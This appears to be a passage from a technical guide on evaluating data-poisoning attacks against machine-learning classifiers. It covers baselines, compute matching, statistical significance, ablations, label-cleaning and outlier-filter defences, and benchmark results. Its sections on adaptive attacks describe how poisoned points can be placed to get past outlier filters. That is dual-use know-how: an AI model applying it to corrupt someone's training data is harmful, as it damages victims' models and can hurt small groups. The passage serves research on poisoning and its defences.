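The budget needs particular care when attacks were designed for very different amounts of poison. Some attacks make small changes to every training image and weaken quickly if part of the data stays clean. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports that one such attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 75.6 per cent when it altered 95 per cent of the images, but only to 87.6 per cent when it altered 80 per cent. Such results can't be used to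 predict how the same attack would perform at a budget of 0.03.

### Baselines for each kind of attacker

The right baseline depends on what the attacker may change and which kind of damage the researchers measure. The table lists the simple attacks from the earlier sections.

| What the attacker may do | Baselines for accuracy | Further baselines for disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Add real points unchanged | Random sampling; random hard examples; the highest-loss points from a single ranking | Random hard examples from the smallest combination of group and label |
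| Flip labels in place | Random flips in both classes; random flips in one class; furthest-first flips | Group-linked flips; random flips of one group's positive labels |
| Add real points with either label | All baselines for adding real points; random flipped copies from one or both classes; the highest-loss flipped points | Group-linked flipped copies |
| Add points with chosen features | The poison from which the search starts; copies of the highest-loss permitted point for each label | Group-linked flipped copies as the starting poison |
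| Change recorded groups | – | Random changes to the recorded group |

The strongest baseline is hard to predict. Random flips did more damage than hard examples on Adult, but less on the fairness-constrained COMPAS models. Researchers should therefore run every baseline in the relevant row, pick the strongest on validation data and compare the new attack with that one.

A comparison between rows can still be useful for measuring how much a capability helps an attacker. Koh and colleagues ran a version of ALFA on the Enron emails in which the attacker picked test emails, flipped their labels and added them to the training set. At a budget of 0.03, this raised the test error by 2 percentage points. Their own attacks, which also changed the features, raised it by 15 to 20 points despite facing more defences. They conclude that control over labels alone gives an attacker little power. Both attackers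 saw the test set, so unequal knowledge of it doesn't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show that an attacker who controls the features needs a sophisticated search, which the corner attack described earlier would test.

### Matching the amount of computation

An attack that retrains the model many times can try many sets of poison and keep the best, so part of its advantage may come from the number of attempts. To control for this, researchers can give random flipping the same number of training runs. Each run uses a new random set of flips, and the attacker keeps the set that does the most damage on validation data.

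If the damage varies between draws according to a normal distribution, the expected result of the best draw depends only on the number of draws:

| Random draws | Expected distance of the best draw from the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Chan and Tong's attack builds 100 candidate datasets, so its random baseline should also get 100 draws. Paudice and colleagues' greedy flip attack needs 1,810 training runs for 20 flips. The best draw from a random baseline with as many runs would be about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean. Each extra draw helps less, so a researcher who lacks the compute for 1,810 runs could learn most of what matters from 100.

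The unconstrained COMPAS model of Chang and colleagues averaged 94.0 per cent accuracy under random label flips, with a standard deviation of about one point. The most damaging of 100 random draws might therefore lower accuracy to about 91.5 per cent. The optimised labelling attack lowered it to 84.8 per cent, so extra random draws could not account for most of its advantage.

Even 91.5 per cent is probably too pessimistic for the victim. The standard deviation across runs includes changes of dataset as well as changes of poison. With 528 test points and an accuracy of 94 per cent, the choice of test points alone produces a standard deviation of

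√(0.94 × 0.06/528) ≈ 0.010,

or one percentage point. Nearly all of the observed variation could therefore be present even if every random set of flips were equally harmful. The figure of 2.5 standard deviations is then an upper guide to what an attacker could gain by trying 100 sets on one dataset. A better estimate would come from fixing the dataset and varying only the flips.

The number of training runs is also only a rough measure of computation. The min–max attack updates a single model once per poisoned point and never retrains it, so a few random draws would be a fair match. A single metagradient can require as much computation as several training runs. In such cases it is simpler to give both attackers the same total computing time, including the time spent choosing settings.

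The best of many versions will also look stronger than it is if researchers report the same measurement they used to select it. If 336 versions of an attack were equally strong and each measurement had an independent random error of one point, the best version would appear about 2.9 points stronger than the average. Koh and colleagues tested all 336 of their combinations on one test set, so the errors partly cancel and the bias should be smaller. Their attacker is allowed to know the test set, so researchers should also be able to use that set to select the baseline's best draw. If the attacker isn't supposed to know the test set, researchers need to measure the chosen version again on new data.

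### Detectable and important differences

Random sampling and random flipping left the unconstrained COMPAS model with average accuracies of 94.3 and 94.0 per cent over 100 runs each. Take the standard deviations to be 0.9 and 1.0 points. Each standard deviation describes how much single runs differ from one another. The standard error describes how uncertain the average is, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. For the difference between two averages of independent runs, it is

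√(0.9²/100 + 1.0²/100) ≈ 0.13 points.

The observed difference of 0.3 points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. If the two attacks were equally harmful, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 3 per cent of the time, so most researchers would call it statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.56 points.

The experiment can detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points, but this hardly matters to an attacker or a victim. It amounts to fewer than two of the 528 test examples, and to under 1 per cent of the 33-point gap between the clean model and a constant classifier. The distributions of single runs overlap so much that random sampling would do more damage than random flipping in about four of ten pairs of runs.

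With ten runs each, the same difference would be only 0.7 standard errors, and with 1,000 it would be about seven. Whether a difference is detectable therefore depends on the number of runs, but its importance does not. Researchers can avoid confusing the two by deciding before the experiment how large a difference would matter, then reporting the difference with its confidence interval. A paper that reports "94.3 ± 0.9" should also state whether 0.9 is a standard deviation or a standard error, because in this example the standard error is ten times smaller than the standard deviation.

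Rounding also matters when differences are this small. Averages reported as 94.3 and 94.0 could differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points, or 1.5 to 3 standard errors.

The calculation assumes independent runs, but repeated splits of the same few thousand records overlap, so the true uncertainty about new data is larger than calculated. Researchers can make the comparison more precise by testing both attacks on the same splits and analysing the difference in accuracy on each split. If the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.8 across splits, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.13 to 0.06.

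Comparing many attacks also produces some false positives. Ten attacks make 45 pairs, and about two of those would differ significantly at the 5 per cent level even if all ten attacks were equally harmful.

A single run gives no direct estimate of how much results vary between random seeds. In Khan and Abusaqer's single-seed experiment, a linear SVM lost less accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.2 than at 0.1. The difference is 12 of 2,000 test images, and another seed might well reverse it.

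Random errors also push up measures of disparity such as the equalised-odds gap. The COMPAS test set has about 38 positive cases from the smaller racial group and 168 from the larger one. If a classifier had a true error rate of 10 per cent in every combination of group and label, its measured error rates on these two sets would still differ by 0.04 on average by chance. The gap is the larger of two such differences, which raises it further. Averaging over more runs gives a more precise estimate of the average gap but doesn't bring it closer to zero. Researchers should therefore compare the gap under an attack with the gap of the same model without one.

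### Finding the source of the gain

An optimised attack usually combines several ideas, any of which could explain a better result. To find out which one matters, researchers run an ablation study, repeating the experiment with one component removed at a time. Each reduced version needs its own tuning, because a step size that suits only the full attack will make the reduced versions look weaker than they are.

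Koh and colleagues tested their gradient attack on Enron, which raised the test error from 3 to 23 per cent, by removing some of its components. Removing a step that prepares the poison for rounding to whole word counts lowered the error by a few percentage points. They then removed two more components, a smooth approximation of the hinge loss and the use of many copies of a few poisoned points. The remaining attack, which is close to earlier gradient attacks, never raised the error above 10 per cent.

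In these results, the added components account for more than half of the damage. But the researchers removed the last two together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The distinction matters because copying points requires no gradients. Filling the budget with copies of one flipped point from each class, much as the anchoring attack does, would show how much of the gain comes from concentration.

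A component's effect can also depend on the budget, so testing only at a small budget might make it look unimportant. One part of the attack repeatedly updates its estimate of which points the victim's outlier filter will accept. On Enron, at a budget of 0.03, this part added only a few points of error. On handwritten 1s and 7s, at a budget of 0.3, the attack raised the error by 1.1 points without it and by 7.5 with it.

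Removing components one at a time can also be misleading if two of them do the same job. Suppose an attack's disparity term and its ranking by loss can each find the smallest combination of group and label. Removing either one might change nothing, although removing both would ruin the attack. Researchers can catch this by also starting from a simple baseline and adding one component at a time, as in the ladder of sampling attacks described earlier.

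### How label cleaning changes the ranking

Victims may clean their data before training, and cleaning may change which attack does the most damage. Paudice and colleagues tested a defence that gives each training point the most common label among its k nearest neighbours if at least a fraction η of those neighbours have that label. They set η to 0.5 and chose k using a small trusted validation set.

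When the greedy attack flipped 20 per cent of the labels, this defence kept the error close to its clean level on the breast-cancer data and Spambase, and only slightly above it on handwritten digits. The attack did not account for the defence, so these results do not show how well the defence would withstand an attacker who did.

Cleaning would probably remove most random flips too. If every true label in a region is positive and the attacker flips 20 per cent of them at random, then with k = 10 a point has a majority of correctly labelled neighbours 97 per cent of the time. Flips near the boundary are more likely to remain because their neighbours have mixed labels, but they also do less damage. Cleaning could therefore reduce or eliminate the advantage of furthest-first flips over nearest-first flips.

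Concentrated flips could produce the opposite result. If 60 per cent of the labels in a region are wrong, a majority of a point's ten neighbours will have the wrong label 63 per cent of the time. The defence would then change many of the remaining correct labels to wrong ones. An attacker who expects this defence should try to create such local majorities, which neither furthest-first nor random flipping is designed to do.

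### Outlier filters and adaptive attacks

An outlier filter discards unusual training points instead of relabelling them. Koh and colleagues tested five filters, each of which removed the 5 per cent of points in each class that looked most unusual by one criterion. The criteria included distance from the class centre, distance from the nearest neighbours and loss under a model trained on all the data. None of the existing attacks they tested got past these filters.

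Adaptive attacks take the defence into account. An attacker can defeat a nearest-neighbour filter by placing many poisoned points close together, so that each has others nearby. To pass a filter based on distance from the class centre, the attacker searches only among points that the filter would keep. To pass a filter based on loss, the attacker picks points that the model will fit well once it has learned from the poison.

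The last of these changes had a large effect on the min–max attack. The basic version keeps adding high-loss points, which a loss filter removes. On Enron, at a budget of 0.03, it reached a test error of only 10.0 per cent against that filter, while the improved version reached at least 23.7 per cent against every filter. A comparison without defences would not have shown the main benefit of the change.

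Rankings can also depend on how closely the victim matches the attacker's assumptions. When the victim used regularisation ten times weaker than the attacker expected, the gradient attack caused less than 10 per cent error against the filter based on distance from the class centre, while the improved min–max attack still caused 22 per cent.

If the optimised attack can adapt to the defence, the baseline should be allowed to adapt too, because otherwise the comparison mainly measures knowledge of the defence. Koh and colleagues adapted the baseline ALFA by restricting it to flipped points that the filter would keep. For random flips, the attacker can discard any draw that the filter would remove and draw again. The budget should also include the poisoned points that the filter catches, since the attacker had to supply them.

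The results should include the defended model's accuracy without an attack and how much clean data the defence discards. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a defence that compares training images with a few that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. Against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data. A rival defence was better at stopping backdoor attacks, but it discarded so much data that accuracy fell below 50 per cent. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which a defended model performed worse under attack than an undefended one.

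### Why cleaning can harm small groups

Cleaning methods also change genuine data, and they may change one class more than the other. Paudice and colleagues expect their method to relabel similar shares of genuine points in both classes, so that the resulting errors have little effect. That is plausible if the classes are equally common wherever they overlap, but not if one is rare there.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the genuine points in some region are positives from a small group and the other 70 per cent are negatives from a larger one. With k = 10 and η = 0.5, the method would relabel about 85 per cent of the positives as negative but only about 5 per cent of the negatives as positive. A model might have used group membership to tell the two kinds of case apart, but group membership has much less effect on the distance between points because it is only one of many features. After cleaning,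 the model would learn to predict negative for nearly everyone in the region, and the error rate among the small group's positives would rise even without an attack.

Filters based on loss can have a similar effect, because correctly labelled points from a small group are often hard examples. In Chang and colleagues' clean COMPAS set, a filter that removes 5 per cent of the positive cases removes about 41 points. If all of them came from the smaller racial group, the filter would remove 27 per cent of that group's positive cases.

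This would also make a fairness-constrained model easier to attack. At a budget of 0.1, poison can already make up 58 per cent of the smallest combination of group and label. If the filter removed 41 of the 152 genuine points but none of the poison, that share would rise to 66 per cent. Evaluations of a defence should therefore include error rates for each combination of group and label, with and without an attack.

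### How test conditions change the results

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues measured how strongly published results depend on the experimental set-up. They studied targeted and backdoor attacks, so their success rates do not measure losses of overall accuracy. They first recreated four attacks under conditions close to the original ones, with 100 trials each, and found success rates from 69 to 92 per cent. They then changed one condition at a time.

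Feature collision, which alters training images so that a network represents them much like the target image, succeeded in 92 per cent of trials under its original conditions. When the victim used ordinary data augmentation, randomly cropping and flipping the training images, the rate fell to 51 per cent. The success rate of Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisoned images in the network's internal representation, fell from 88 to 19 per cent. Another attack's success rate fell from 69 to 18 per cent when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of an older network. Feature collision succeeded only 7 per cent of the time when the target was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for.

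Earlier comparisons between these attacks were uneven. The original Convex Polytope experiments set a hard limit on the change to each pixel for that attack, but compared it with a version of feature collision that only penalised large changes. The original tests also used few trials, between ten and 50 in three of the papers. If an attack succeeds half of the time, ten trials give a standard error of 16 percentage points. Even with 100 trials each, the success rates of 92 and 88 per cent differ by less than one standard error.

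Using the same percentage of poison did not make experiments on training sets of different sizes comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1 per cent while changing the size of the training set, and found no consistent trend in success rates. Feature collision did better than Convex Polytope at some sizes and worse at others.

They therefore built a benchmark with fixed datasets, budgets and limits on pixel changes. Every attack also has the same randomly chosen targets, which removes one source of variation. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the six attacks. In the "final layer" columns, the attacker knows the network, and the victim trains only its last layer on the poisoned data.

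| Attack | CIFAR-10, final layer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, final layer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0 | 1.3 | 49.0 | 4.0 |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0 | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 44.0 |
| Witches' Brew | – | 26.0 | – | 32.0 |

The success rate of Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of Convex Polytope, fell from 85 to 2.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 when the victim trained from scratch. It was 8.5 per cent when the victim trained the final layer of a network that the attacker didn't know. Witches' Brew, which matches the poison's gradients to those that would make the model misclassify the target, was by far the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 when the victim trained from scratch.

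On TinyImageNet, the researchers ran only 25 trials of each attack because each trial took a lot of computation. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 (44 per cent) and the attack it was compared with succeeded in eight (32 per cent). That difference is less than one standard error, so it doesn't establish a new ranking.

*SoK* (2025), a newer benchmark, evaluates more than 32 attacks and defences in federated learning under a common set-up, varying the learning algorithm and how much the parties' data differ. Earlier studies had mostly tested defences against poisoned data separately from those against manipulated models.

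In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the attacks from the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues to study differences between targets. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and tried to make a network assign each one to every other class, with eight trials for each pair of image and class. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but the attack succeeded every time for 59 per cent of the pairs and less than 40 per cent of the time for 17 per cent.

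The researchers could predict much of this variation without running an attack, by measuring how often clean models classified the target correctly during training. Targets that clean models rarely got wrong were harder to poison. For some of the classes the attacker aimed for, the average success rate was 47 per cent on these targets, compared with 94 per cent on targets that clean models often got wrong. A new attack could therefore look stronger than an old one just because its authors tested it on easier targets.

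Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets. For attacks on overall accuracy, the closest equivalent is to report each dataset separately and include some that are hard to poison. In experiments by Suya and colleagues, attacks did far more damage on Enron than on any other dataset, so an average over datasets would depend mostly on how many easily poisoned ones it included.
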